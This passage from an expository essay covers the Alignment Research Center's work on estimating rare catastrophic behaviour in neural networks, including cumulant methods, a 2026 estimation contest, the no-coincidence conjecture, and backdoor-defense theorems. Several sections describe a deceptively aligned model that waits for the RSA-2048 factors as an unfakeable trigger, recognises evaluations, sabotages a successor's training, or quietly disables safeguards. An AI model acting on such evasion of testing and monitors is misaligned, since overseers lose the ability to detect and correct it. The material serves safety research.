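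for each output, where θ stands for the weights, and that G runs in time O(n/ε²). It is therefore faster than sampling by a factor of n, up to constants. The theorem requires ε² to be at most of order 1/n², though not smaller than every power of 1/n. It also requires polynomial activation functions. ReLU isn't a polynomial, but Wu and colleagues believe that the proof would extend to it with more work.

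The factor of n is the advantage over sampling at the least favourable ε. Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of order 1/n^K, and the efficient third-order version takes about n³ operations. Sampling would need n³ runs, or n⁵ operations in all, to reach the same error, so the advantage at that accuracy is n². If we need slightly more accuracy than the second-order version can give, we have to use the third-order version, and the advantage falls to n.

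For safety, the most important part of the formula is the small θ under the first expectation sign, which means the theorem limits the squared error *averaged over random weights*. At most one random network in a hundred can have a squared error more than a hundred times the average. But if the average is a millionth, the theorem still allows one network in a million to have a squared error of 1, which is about what we would expect from a single run. The chance of drawing a trained network's weights at random is far smaller than one in a million, so the estimator could be badly wrong on every trained network without violating the theorem. The theorem behind the largest-number proofs, by contrast, holds for any weights.

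The Alignment Research Center says that the method itself, not just the proof, relies on random weights, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important. For example, training could make ten neurons jointly dependent even though any nine of them look independent. An algorithm that stops at the third order would miss this dependence. The Center hopes that an explanation updated at each training step could identify which high-order cumulants the estimator should track.

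### Experiments at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested the method on random ReLU networks and measured the true averages with 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) runs of each. At width 256, with two hidden layers, their best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for the same number of operations. With four hidden layers the factor was 10 to 100. With eight, the fourth-order versions did worse than sampling. (These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time, the unoptimised code is often slower than sampling.)

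The method becomes less accurate in deeper networks because it makes a new approximation at every layer, whereas the error of sampling doesn't depend on depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, and their measurements roughly agree.

The experiment most like estimating the risk of a catastrophe replaces the last ReLU with a test of whether its input is above 3, so the average output is the probability of a rare event. The third-order cumulant method used about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that many runs, sampling is worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The cumulant method had a typical relative error of under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower than that, around two in a million, and it beat all the alternatives until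 the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

This is a success at estimating events that the same amount of sampling would almost never produce. But these are rare events of a mild kind. A neuron in a random network exceeds 3 when many small contributions happen to point the same way, not when a signal triggers a separate mechanism, so we can infer a lot about how often this happens from the centre of the distribution.

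Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the method has good guarantees only for random networks, and the smaller network's weights stop being random once training starts.

### The estimation contest

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center and AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, opened a contest to improve on these results. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed budget of operations. The contest allowed any method, including sampling, but in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* the Center strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

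In the first phase, with networks 256 wide and 32 layers deep, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a contestant's survey of the published entries, explains why. At this depth, tracking only means and covariances gave a mean squared error about 40 times that of plain sampling. An error in the means passes through each layer almost unchanged, so the errors from 32 layers accumulate. Third-order cumulants gave a 46-fold gain at depth 4 but only a 1.3-fold gain at depth 32. One contestant got a threefold improvement by multiplying the covariance method's answer by 0.992, a number nobody has derived from theory. Several teams used the cumulant calculation to guide or correct a sampler. The survey doesn't explain how the very best entries worked, because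 the contestants behind them published nothing.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks 1,024 wide and 16 layers deep to give cumulant methods a better chance. If the error scales as (L/n)^K, as conjectured, this makes the third-order error 512 times smaller. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo puts the advantage of cumulant methods over sampling at about 200-fold for networks of this size, measured by the contest's score, which is the error multiplied by the share of the budget used. 504aldo ranked about tenth in September 2026, using code that the AI model Claude wrote. Submissions closed in October, and under AIcrowd's rules the final ranking uses new networks.

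One of 504aldo's improvements halved the error by replacing most of the fourth-order calculation with the covariances multiplied by one constant per layer. 504aldo fitted the constants to eight sample networks and doesn't know why the shortcut works. It should also work on other random networks, since they will resemble those eight. But nobody could assume the same of a trained network, and these methods are meant to avoid such assumptions. The Alignment Research Center accordingly says in its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* that it is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

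The contest covered only networks with random weights, so its results don't settle the broader question about trained networks. Cumulant methods can beat sampling by a wide margin, but even among random networks, which method does better depends on the network's shape.

### Independence until someone shows otherwise

Cumulant propagation first appeared in an appendix to the 2022 paper in which Christiano, Neyman and Xu discuss the presumption of independence. Their paper is about a more general object, a heuristic estimator. This would be an algorithm that takes a precisely defined quantity, together with any number of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Where no argument links X and Y, it takes the average of their product to be the product of their averages:

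$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y].$$

Mathematicians often reason this way about prime numbers. A number near N has about a 1 in ln N chance of being prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs below a million in which both are prime. But if n is odd then so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate, and similar facts about divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lower it to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169. Cumulant propagation makes the same kind of presumption when it sets all cumulants above order K to zero.

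The 2022 paper lists properties that a general heuristic estimator should have, but it doesn't supply one. According to the paper, no existing candidate has all of these properties. The paper also leaves open whether any estimator could accept good arguments of this sort without also accepting spurious ones.

The Center now prefers the word "mechanistic" to "heuristic". It has no formal definition of the word, but the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose that a function takes n bits and outputs a number, and that the best available argument suggests an average of 0. An estimator tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would conclude that the average is 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer

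$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because it knows the output for a hundred inputs and has learned no reason why the others should be similar. With 20-bit inputs that is about 0.0001. If the function really does always output 1, the Center believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator mustn't answer 1 until it has the explanation.

This rule looks perverse for an ordinary function, but it makes more sense if the function might be a deceptively aligned model. The Alignment Research Center also applies it to parts of a model. If two neurons are correlated on a hundred samples, the estimator isn't allowed to assume that they are correlated in general. It can still run the network, even on randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from the results.

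### The matching sampling principle

An estimator that refuses to generalise might seem bound to lose to one that does. The Center conjectures that it need not. According to the matching sampling principle, for every architecture M there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every setting θ of the weights there is an explanation π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0

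$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\, M_\theta(c,x)\big],$$

and G takes at most a constant factor longer than 1/ε² runs of the network. The right-hand side is exactly the mean squared error of a sampler with 1/ε² runs. Both c and x are random strings of bits. The context c is there to prevent a trick: if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply state it. With a random context there are too many possible questions for the explanation to list the answers.

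The Center believes this because a wrong guess must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits seems like it should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. A sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that different gates share inputs, in which case the explanation can include that fact. Or it might be that only the first ten bits affect the output, and 49% of their 1,024 settings happen to give 1. Then the explanation only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, and the estimator can run all 1,024 cases.

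The claim is very broad. Wu and colleagues point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. The talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. The principle is not yet fully formal because the word "mechanistic" is undefined.

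Matching sampling isn't enough for rare catastrophes. Suppose the catastrophe probability is $10^{-12}$ and the budget is a million runs, so ε² = $10^{-6}$. An output that is 1 with a tiny probability p has a variance of about p. The inequality therefore allows a squared error of $10^{-6} \times 10^{-12} = 10^{-18}$, or an error of $10^{-9}$, which is a thousand times the probability itself. Even an estimator that always output zero would satisfy the inequality. The Center hopes that an estimator able to match sampling on every network would have to exploit structure so well that it would far outperform sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of it, but the principle doesn't imply this.

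Some of the Center's researchers had also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always do slightly better than sampling. A sampler's squared error after N runs shrinks as 1/N, so the sum of its errors over all N grows without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. They hoped that a mechanistic estimator's errors could always have a finite sum. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that such estimators exist for several problems, including estimating the fraction of settings that satisfy a random logic formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim and produced the disproof. The original principle remains a conjecture, and it doesn't guarantee any improvement over sampling.

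### Finding explanations during training

The principle is only that a good explanation exists. An explanation is useful only if someone can find it, so the Alignment Research Center has a second version, called "train and explain". Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights. The conjecture is that every such T has an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed, runs for at most a constant factor longer than T, and produces an explanation good enough for the estimator to match sampling on average over seeds as well as contexts.

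The conjecture formalizes the Center's plan to track structure during training. If E took as long as training, the total time would double, which the Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

The estimator doesn't check the explanation. Suppose a training algorithm tries random weights until it finds some whose average output is unusually high by luck. The explaining algorithm has access to the training, so it can report this, but it has no short way to prove it, and the estimator has to rely on the report. Unlike a computer-checked proof, the estimate therefore depends on an accurate record of the training.

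The second version also gives weaker assurance, because it limits the average error over training runs. If one seed in a million led to a network for which the estimate was badly wrong, the average might hardly change. A developer who wants to make a claim about the particular network they are about to release has to argue that the estimate isn't badly wrong for that network.

### What a missed dependence costs

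In the Center's simplest example of a large gain, a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold, each with probability $10^{-6}$. If examining the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. It would take about $10^{18}$ random samples to see one catastrophe, but the Center says that about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

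Three million runs would probably be too few. With a million runs per condition, there is a 75% chance that at least one condition never occurs, which would make the estimated product zero. A hundred million runs per condition would estimate the product to within about 17%, and that number of runs is still negligible compared with $10^{18}$.

The independence assumption matters far more than the number of runs. Suppose a shared cause makes the other two conditions hold in one in a thousand of the cases where the first holds. The true probability is then at least $10^{-9}$, a billion times the estimate. In a hundred million runs, the first condition would hold only about a hundred times, probably never together with the other two. The samples would therefore look the same as if the conditions were independent, and only an understanding of the model could reveal the shared cause.

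An estimator can be wrong even about a network whose output never varies. A network might compute a bit that looks random, compute the same bit again in another part, and output 1 if the two agree. It always outputs 1, but an estimator that treats the two bits as independent coin tosses puts the probability of a 1 at 0.5. Ten runs would cast doubt on that figure, but a mechanistic estimator isn't allowed to generalise from them. It needs the explanation that both parts compute the same function.

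That is easy to see if the two parts have identical weights. If someone has rewritten one part to look nothing like the other, the explanation still exists, but it may be infeasible to recover from the finished weights. This is one reason the Center wants to watch training.

### Whether every coincidence has an explanation

All of this depends on what the Center calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if something in mathematics is extremely improbable under a heuristic estimate but happens anyway, there is a reason for it. Examples of such a coincidence would be if there were only finitely many twin primes, or if a random-looking circuit returned every input unchanged.

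In 2025 the Center turned the idea into a precise computational conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits on strings of 3n bits, where each output comes from exactly one input. In some of these circuits, no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 20, about a trillion inputs end in 20 zeros, and in a random circuit about one in a million of them should give an output that also ends in 20 zeros. We would therefore expect about a million such cases, and the chance of there being none is roughly e to the power of minus a million.

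The conjecture is that a fast checking program exists which takes a circuit and an explanation. For every circuit with the property, the program must accept at least one reasonably short explanation. For at least 99% of random circuits, it must reject every explanation. This is weaker than requiring a proof of the property, since the program may be wrong about up to 1% of random circuits.

As of December 2026, the conjecture appears to be open. If P equaled NP, a fast program could decide the property without any explanation, and the conjecture would be true. A refutation would therefore prove that P ≠ NP, which nobody has done. Dunbar and Aaronson have proposed using wide random neural networks instead of circuits in the conjecture.

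A worst-case safety claim needs the statement to hold for "every circuit". A few inexplicable exceptions don't matter for an average over random networks, but training searches through possible weights and may find one of those exceptions. If some networks behaved catastrophically for reasons no explanation could capture, an estimator would give them the same reassuring estimate as the rest.

There is a simple argument that a strange property always has some explanation, in the sense of a shorter description of the network. If only one network in 2^k has the property, we can list all the networks that have it and identify ours by its position in the list, which takes k fewer bits than writing out the weights. But recovering the weights from this description means searching through all possible networks, and a useful explanation has to be quick to unpack as well as short. For trained networks,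 the Center's Michael Winer gives the example of AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The rules, the learning algorithm and the random seed determine all its weights, but unpacking that description means repeating the training. Winer's best guess is that an explanation should consist of a series of descriptions, each longer than the last and faster to run.

Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center in June 2026 but in a personal capacity, calls the ideas about structure "half-baked" and says the Center doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. By then, the most the Center had reported on trained networks was partial progress on those with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the second layer of weights. Winer thinks good toy examples would be a huge win and continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

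## A model that behaves until it sees a number nobody can yet compute

Suppose somebody overcomes these difficulties and builds an estimator that gives the exact probability of catastrophe for any trained network. A thought experiment by Paul Christiano, the executive director of the Alignment Research Center, shows how a dangerous model could still pass.

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that existing computers can't find using publicly known methods. Christiano's model behaves well until its input contains those primes, then behaves badly. It doesn't have to store the primes, because it can check whether any number in its input divides RSA-2048. The essay *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* treats this as the worst possible case of distribution shift. In the discussion beneath it, a reader quotes Christiano's point that even testers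 who understood the model perfectly couldn't make it misbehave without factoring the number.

A deceptively aligned model might choose such a signal because testers can't fake it, since the model could detect false factors with a simple division. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center uses a milder trigger, where a model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers can fake that trigger by putting a false date in a prompt, which a careless model will believe.

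### An exact estimate that misses the danger

Suppose the testers add a random 1,024-bit number to every prompt. There are $2^{1023}$ numbers of that length, and two of them are the primes, so the chance of including one is

$$\frac{2}{2^{1023}} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{-308}.$$

Choosing only among primes raises the chance to about $10^{-305}$. The elliptic-curve factoring method, which depends on luck, would do better. Run for a few days on one processor, it would have very roughly a one in $10^{50}$ chance of finding a factor. But all these figures are far below $10^{-15}$, the risk per input that seemed acceptable for a system answering a billion requests.

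The primes may one day be certain to appear when the model is in use, because once somebody factors the number, news reports will print the result and any model given those reports will see it. Even if only one prompt in a million contains the primes, K has to be about 5 × $10^{301}$ to cover the shift from the random-number tests. The K-times bound then limits the risk to one in a million. That is already the share of prompts that contain the primes, so the estimate contributes nothing, even though it was exactly right about the inputs it covered.

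### When a deceptive model gives itself away

The Alignment Research Center argues that crude estimates are tolerable because even a good deceiver sometimes mistakes a test for real use, which gives it a higher probability of catastrophe than a harmless model. The K-times bound, applied in reverse, shows how large this gap must be. If a model acts catastrophically in a fraction b of real uses, and no input is more than K times as likely in use as in testing, its probability of catastrophe in testing is at least b/K. With b = $10^{-3}$ and K = $10^6$, that minimum is $10^{-9}$.

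The Center gives an example of how rarely a harmless model might reach a catastrophic action by accident. Suppose the detector flags an action only if it is "too large" in 20 specific directions at once, and the model has one feature for each direction, each active on one input in a hundred. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active at once is $(1/100)^{20} = 10^{-40}$. An estimator could be wrong about both models' probabilities by a factor of $10^{15}$ and still rank the models correctly.

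The gap depends on how well the model's evidence can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose the model initially considers the two equally likely. If it then sees an input that is K times more likely in real use than in a test, it should assign a probability of 1/(K + 1) to being in a test. A model that acts only when it is 99.9999% sure it is in real use therefore needs inputs that are about a million times more likely there. If few inputs are that revealing, the model must either act rarely or make more mistakes. The primes are nearly perfect evidence, so a model that waits for them can be arbitrarily cautious and still be certain to act one day.

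The deceptive model's catastrophe probability under the random-number tests is $10^{-308}$, far below the harmless model's $10^{-40}$, so anyone who ranked the two by their exact probabilities would release the deceptive one.

The gap can also vanish if a catastrophe detector makes mistakes. Image classifiers confidently mislabel certain odd pictures, and a catastrophe detector may likewise flag certain harmless actions. If a harmless model triggers such false alarms on one input in a billion, its measured probability of catastrophe is also $10^{-9}$, and the Center concedes that the two models would then look alike.

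Models that recognise tests more reliably make the gap smaller. Christiano writes in *returning to arc* (2026) that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, and that an AI that wanted people to deploy it as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned. This makes sampling less useful, but it doesn't by itself defeat an estimator, since a model that mistakes one test in a trillion for real use does so with a probability far above $10^{-40}$.

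### Distributions that nobody can sample from

The figure of $10^{-308}$ assumes that testers must be able to produce the inputs. The Alignment Research Center wants to drop this requirement, and uses RSA-2048 to explain why. Its example is the distribution of ordinary prompts with the two prime factors of RSA-2048 added. This distribution is precisely defined, because only one pair of primes fits. The probability of catastrophe under it is 1, but nobody can draw a sample from it.

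A sampling method can't start here because it needs the number's digits. A mechanistic estimator doesn't need them, so it might work. It would have to find the part of the network that tests for division, establish that harmful behaviour follows when the test succeeds, and deduce from the definition that the test always succeeds. If the testers gave such prompts a weight of one in a thousand in a broader D, the estimate would be at least 0.001, and K for these prompts would be at most 1,000.

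*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* formalizes an earlier version of this idea from Christiano. The adversary proposes a "pseudo-input", a description such as "an input that contains X", instead of an actual input. Christiano required that it be reasonably easy for a good model to behave acceptably on every permitted description, and easy for the adversary to find a description on which a bad model misbehaves. The permitted descriptions can't include "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because then no model could pass.

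Some descriptions fit no input at all, and a model that would misbehave only on an impossible input is harmless. A participant in the discussion of *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* considers asking the adversary to prove that a matching input exists. This is easy for RSA-2048, since a short calculation proves that it has factors without finding them. But the model could wait instead for a text whose 512-bit SHA-512 hash consists entirely of zeros. Cryptographers strongly expect that such texts exist, but nobody has proved it. A heuristic estimate handles this better than a proof does. If such hashes behave like random codes, about $2^{512}$ of the possible 1,024-bit texts have the all-zero hash, so there is almost certainly at least one. (Whether anybody will ever find one is a separate question, and the answer is probably no.)

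Another participant suggests letting the adversary edit the network. A small change could turn "misbehave if the primes appear" into "misbehave". But the same kind of edit might make a harmless model look dangerous, for instance by turning its ability to predict a hostile opponent into hostile behaviour of its own.

These remedies all require a person or program to identify the trigger. The Center's examples of other triggers include a different cryptographic puzzle and a forecast of the future "based on arcane sociological principles". An estimator that explained the whole computation could perhaps find the trigger in the weights, unless the weights are too hard to analyze.

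Developers could also keep testing after release. The essay points out that once the primes are public, overseers can put them into a test and catch a model that misbehaves as soon as it sees them. They would have to do so before the deployed model sees the primes. A larger worry in the essay is that the model might act earlier, taking steps that look harmless but will disable the safeguards if the primes become known. Overseers can't include the primes when they simulate the consequences of those steps.

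### Knowing the inputs as well as the model does

The Alignment Research Center proposes to fix this by understanding the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. The model in Christiano's example doesn't have the primes, but its plan makes sense only if it predicts that somebody will publish them. Suppose it assigns an 80% probability to this happening while it is in use. An estimate that included this prediction would put the chance of an eventual catastrophe at about 80%, which would make the danger clear.

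David Matolcsi, who spent about a year working on these ideas at the Center, raised several objections in a 2025 essay that is also called *Low probability estimation*. One concerns facts that the model itself hasn't learned. Suppose that analysis shows a model behaving catastrophically whenever a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. (In a real network, the properties wouldn't have such convenient names.) Testers can afford to run 10,000 prompts, and each property turns up twice. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is

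$$\left(\frac{2}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = 8 \times 10^{-12},$$

or eight in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

Perfect correlation would be obvious from the sample, because the same two prompts would have all three properties. A weaker correlation could easily go unnoticed, like the shared cause in the example of three one-in-a-million conditions.

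In that example, understanding the model could reveal the cause. Here, the correlation is a fact about what people type, so studying the weights won't reveal it unless the model has learned it. The Center answered that an estimate doesn't need to account for anything the model hasn't learned. Matolcsi considers this reasonable, but points out that it means giving up on accidental failures. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, sometimes turned hostile towards users in 2023. A model with a rare fault like this probably contains no information about how often users will trigger it. A very rare outburst hardly matters for most purposes, but it could matter a great deal if the model controls critical infrastructure or a military unit.

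Matolcsi also found the standard unclear. The model's "knowledge" might mean probabilities that training has built into the weights, whether or not the model could state them. Researchers at the Center sometimes spoke of what the training algorithm "knows". Matolcsi writes that after a year of trying hard to understand this, he still can't explain it. He asks how likely ChatGPT is, when given ten random words from a dictionary, to write at least a hundred words and end with "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and it is hard to say what training "knows" about their combined probability. If ChatGPT can search the web as it writes, the answer also depends on what is on the web.

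On a simpler reading, a scheming model has some estimate, while it plans, of how likely its signal is to appear. Extracting that number would deal with the RSA-2048 case. But Matolcsi sees no real difference between extracting this belief and extracting any other belief that the model would hide. That is the older problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the Center had hoped its estimates would help to solve. In the Center's standard example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners want to know whether the diamond is still there or the AI has just made the cameras show one. Matolcsi adds that the model's belief about its signal would be found in the particular run in which it plans, so tracing a distribution of inputs through the network seems an odd way to look for it.

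The Center had already acknowledged that its remedy was closely related to this problem. One of its researchers replied to Matolcsi that the risk of noise obscuring tiny estimates was among the most serious objections. He later agreed that any realistic application would have to address facts learned from data.

### Facts about the data and facts about the computation

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, Christiano drew a clearer division. Some of a network's behaviour reflects brute facts about the world. For example, a language model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because of events that its weights can't explain. In 2025 the Center had expected to treat some logical facts the same way, such as the rule that a chess queen is worth nine pawns. This was worrying because "the model tells the truth" might then also be accepted as a brute fact.

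Under the new division, the Center aims to explain everything about a computation, and to take facts as given only when they concern an unknown source of data. For example, the rules of chess and the two programs playing determine how much losing its queen reduces one program's chances against the other, so an estimator should be able to calculate this more accurately than someone who played out a number of games. How often people ask a chatbot for help with homework depends on the people, so it has to be estimated from samples.

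According to Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center, the model and nature need such different treatment because training has heavily optimized the model's weights to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimized nature to do so. Learning about nature from samples is therefore acceptable, as long as the analysis of the model doesn't rely on samples.

In Winer's simplest case, the inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown centre. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true centre is 0, and the model fails on any input above 5. The failure probability is then 2.9 × $10^{-7}$, so 10,000 random inputs will almost certainly include no failures. But the average of those inputs estimates the centre to within about 0.01, which is enough to calculate the failure probability to within about 5%. This calculation assumes that the bell curve holds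 far beyond the observed inputs. Parulekar and Liu's splitting method made a similar assumption about activations, and the choice of tail shape could change its estimates a thousandfold.

A critic might still worry that "this model always behaves nicely" could be learned as a fact about the data. This is possible in principle, because the prompts might come from a process that draws one at random and redraws whenever this particular model would misbehave. Christiano answers that such a process takes about as much information to describe as the model itself, so no learner that prefers simple hypotheses would adopt it. By contrast, a fact about the data such as "Obama follows Barack" takes only a tiny set of parameters to describe.

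The Center would train a predictor to learn the facts about the data, much as developers train any other network. Christiano thinks that a predictor that learns everything about the environment needed to predict the model's training loss will know at least as much about the environment as the model could have learned. This makes the standard of knowing "as much as the model" more definite and answers much of Matolcsi's complaint about it. The predictor also helps with the three rare properties. The limit of 10,000 applied to running the model and the detector, whereas a predictor could learn from billions of documents how often such properties occur together. If the combination is too rare even for that, the estimate still depends on a guess about the world.

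The reply is less helpful for RSA-2048. The estimator is supposed to find how the model responds to the primes, because that is a fact about the computation. But no past prompt contains the event of their publication. The model may have forecast it by reasoning from what it has read about computers and mathematics, perhaps only at the moment of planning. A predictor trained on the same texts could contain all the relevant facts without having drawn that conclusion. Somebody would then have to make the forecast independently or extract it from the model, and extracting it is Matolcsi's problem again. People can make their own forecasts about factoring, but perhaps not about a signal that only the model has thought of.

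So far the division is only a plan. Winer says the Center has spent very little time on real data, though he thinks the problem has become a series of well-defined technical questions. Christiano believes that if the programme fails, it will probably also fail on networks in purely computational settings, which involve no facts about the world. In *returning to arc* he lists separating the two kinds of fact among the Center's most ambitious goals, and gives the Center about a 10% chance of achieving those goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to respond to Christiano's update.

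### The same model under a proof or a regret bound

In principle, formal verification handles Christiano's model correctly. The claim that C(M(x)) = 0 for every x is false because some possible prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048. No sound verifier will certify the claim, even though nobody can yet write down that prompt. If the weights plainly show the division test and what follows from it, a verifier could even use the proof that RSA-2048 has factors to prove that a catastrophic input exists. It could also prove that the model is safe on every prompt that doesn't contain a factor of RSA-2048, and developers could then block the remaining prompts with a few lines of code.

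In practice, developers would learn very little from failing to find a proof for Christiano's model, because verifiers also fail on large harmless networks. For some models, this difficulty has a cryptographic basis. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* describes a method of training models with a hidden flaw that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's behavior by altering an input. Telling these models from ordinary ones is computationally infeasible, even with full access to the weights.

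Suppose the ordinary models satisfy a safety specification that the flawed ones violate. A fast program that could usually prove that an ordinary model meets the specification would never succeed on a flawed one, because the claim would be false. The program could therefore tell the two apart, which is assumed to be infeasible. So no fast program can regularly find these proofs for models of this kind, even if every ordinary model has one.

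Nobody has proved a regret bound for a trained language model, but an infra-Bayesian bound could rule out an agent that waits for the primes. If the hypothesis allows the primes to appear among the agent's observations, the worst case includes an adversary that shows them in the first round, whether or not it can factor. Suppose the agent then misbehaves in every later round and loses one unit of reward each time. Over a million rounds, its regret is about a million, while a bound of 10√T for T rounds allows only 10,000. The bound therefore excludes this agent, however unlikely testers are to come across the primes.

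The bound still doesn't exclude an agent that misbehaves only once after seeing the primes. In Matolcsi's version, the model responds to the primes with a coup, which it would need to carry out only once.

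## Training a model to lower its own estimated risk

The Alignment Research Center wants to use estimates of a model's probability of causing a catastrophe to train the model, as well as to assess it once it is finished. Michael Winer of the center described the intended procedure in 2026. While the model trains, a second process would turn the structure that forms in the weights into explanations for a mechanistic estimator, which also needs a description of the inputs. The developers would then adjust the model until the estimated probability of catastrophe is acceptably small. Catastrophe includes indirect harm, such as a model sabotaging its successor's training so that the successor stages a coup.

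The inputs change during this process too. In the scheme that the Alignment Research Center starts from, one optimizer looks for a distribution D that makes the model M set off the detector C as often as possible, while another adjusts M to set it off less:

$$\min_M \max_D \Pr_{x \sim D}[C(M(x)) = 1].$$

Training a model to lower its own estimated risk is a form of adversarial training in which the adversary proposes distributions instead of single inputs. A fall in the estimate from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-13}$ therefore counts as progress, even if nobody has seen the model fail.

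Training on the estimate also makes it harder to trust, because the number falls when the estimator's error grows in the model's favour as well as when the model becomes safer. Winer's plan therefore calls for an "adversarially robust" estimator, one that stays accurate even when something pushes it towards error. By mid-2026 the Center had no general estimator for trained networks.

### Harm that the detector misses

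Even a perfect estimator measures only how often the detector C triggers, and training the model to lower the estimate makes a small gap in C's coverage much more serious. Suppose that a model acts catastrophically on one input in a million and C catches 99% of these cases. An exact estimate is then 0.99 × $10^{-6}$, very close to the true risk. The developers then train the model until the estimate is $10^{-12}$. This training does not discourage the 1% of catastrophes that C misses, so a risk of about $10^{-8}$ remains, ten thousand times the final estimate. If it is easier for training to hide catastrophes from C than to remove them, the true risk could stay at one in a million.

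The Center's planned remedy is to make C good enough that a model can fool it only deliberately, and then to look for outputs that pass C for an unusual reason. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) sketches how an estimator might find such outputs. The estimator receives an explanation of why the model scores well on its training inputs, and predicts the score those reasons would produce on each new input. If the actual score is good and the predicted one is bad, the good score must have some other cause. For example, a financial assistant might usually score well because it invests sensibly, but score well once because it launders money in a way that the scoring system overlooks.

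A second program, A, would output 1 when C passes an output for such an unusual reason. The developers would train the model to lower the probability that either C or A outputs 1, so replacing an obvious catastrophe with a disguised one would not reduce that probability. This idea is known as mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer reports that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the Center has mostly set it aside for now. The method would also depend on the same kind of estimator as the rest of the procedure, so a single missing piece of structure could hide a catastrophe from both parts.

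### Weights that nobody can feasibly read

The estimator needs an explanation of the network, and extracting one from the finished weights may be infeasible. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proves several theorems about a simplified version of this problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on certain inputs, called triggers. A deceptively aligned model resembles a model with a backdoor because it behaves like a cooperative model except on rare inputs. The training process plays the role of the attacker in this analogy, since no person planted the difference.

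The theorems concern a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D and a function f that outputs 0 or 1. A trigger is drawn at random from D. The attacker then chooses an altered function f*, which must differ from f on the trigger but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Finally, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and has to tell which pair it received.

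The defender judges one input at a time, as a monitor would while a model is in use. This can be easier than determining whether a whole model is clean, which is infeasible for the models with secret keys described earlier. Choosing the trigger at random also helps the defender. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take any two functions that differ on a few inputs and call either one the original, so no defender could do better than guess.

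If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given kind can produce every possible pattern of outputs. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of weights. The defender therefore wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The winning method is to train several new functions on examples labelled by the suspect one, let them vote on the given input, and raise an alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect. Few of the examples fall where f and f* differ, so most of the new functions come out close to f. With d at a million and ε at one in a billion, the proof limits the chance of error to about 1.5%.

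The Alignment Research Center argues that a small ε is the realistic case, because ordinary training would remove misbehaviour that occurred on a larger share of inputs. But it doubts that this defence would work against a deceptive model. The new functions miss the trigger only because it was chosen at random, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on the model's own reasoning. Training a new model from scratch could also produce the same deception.

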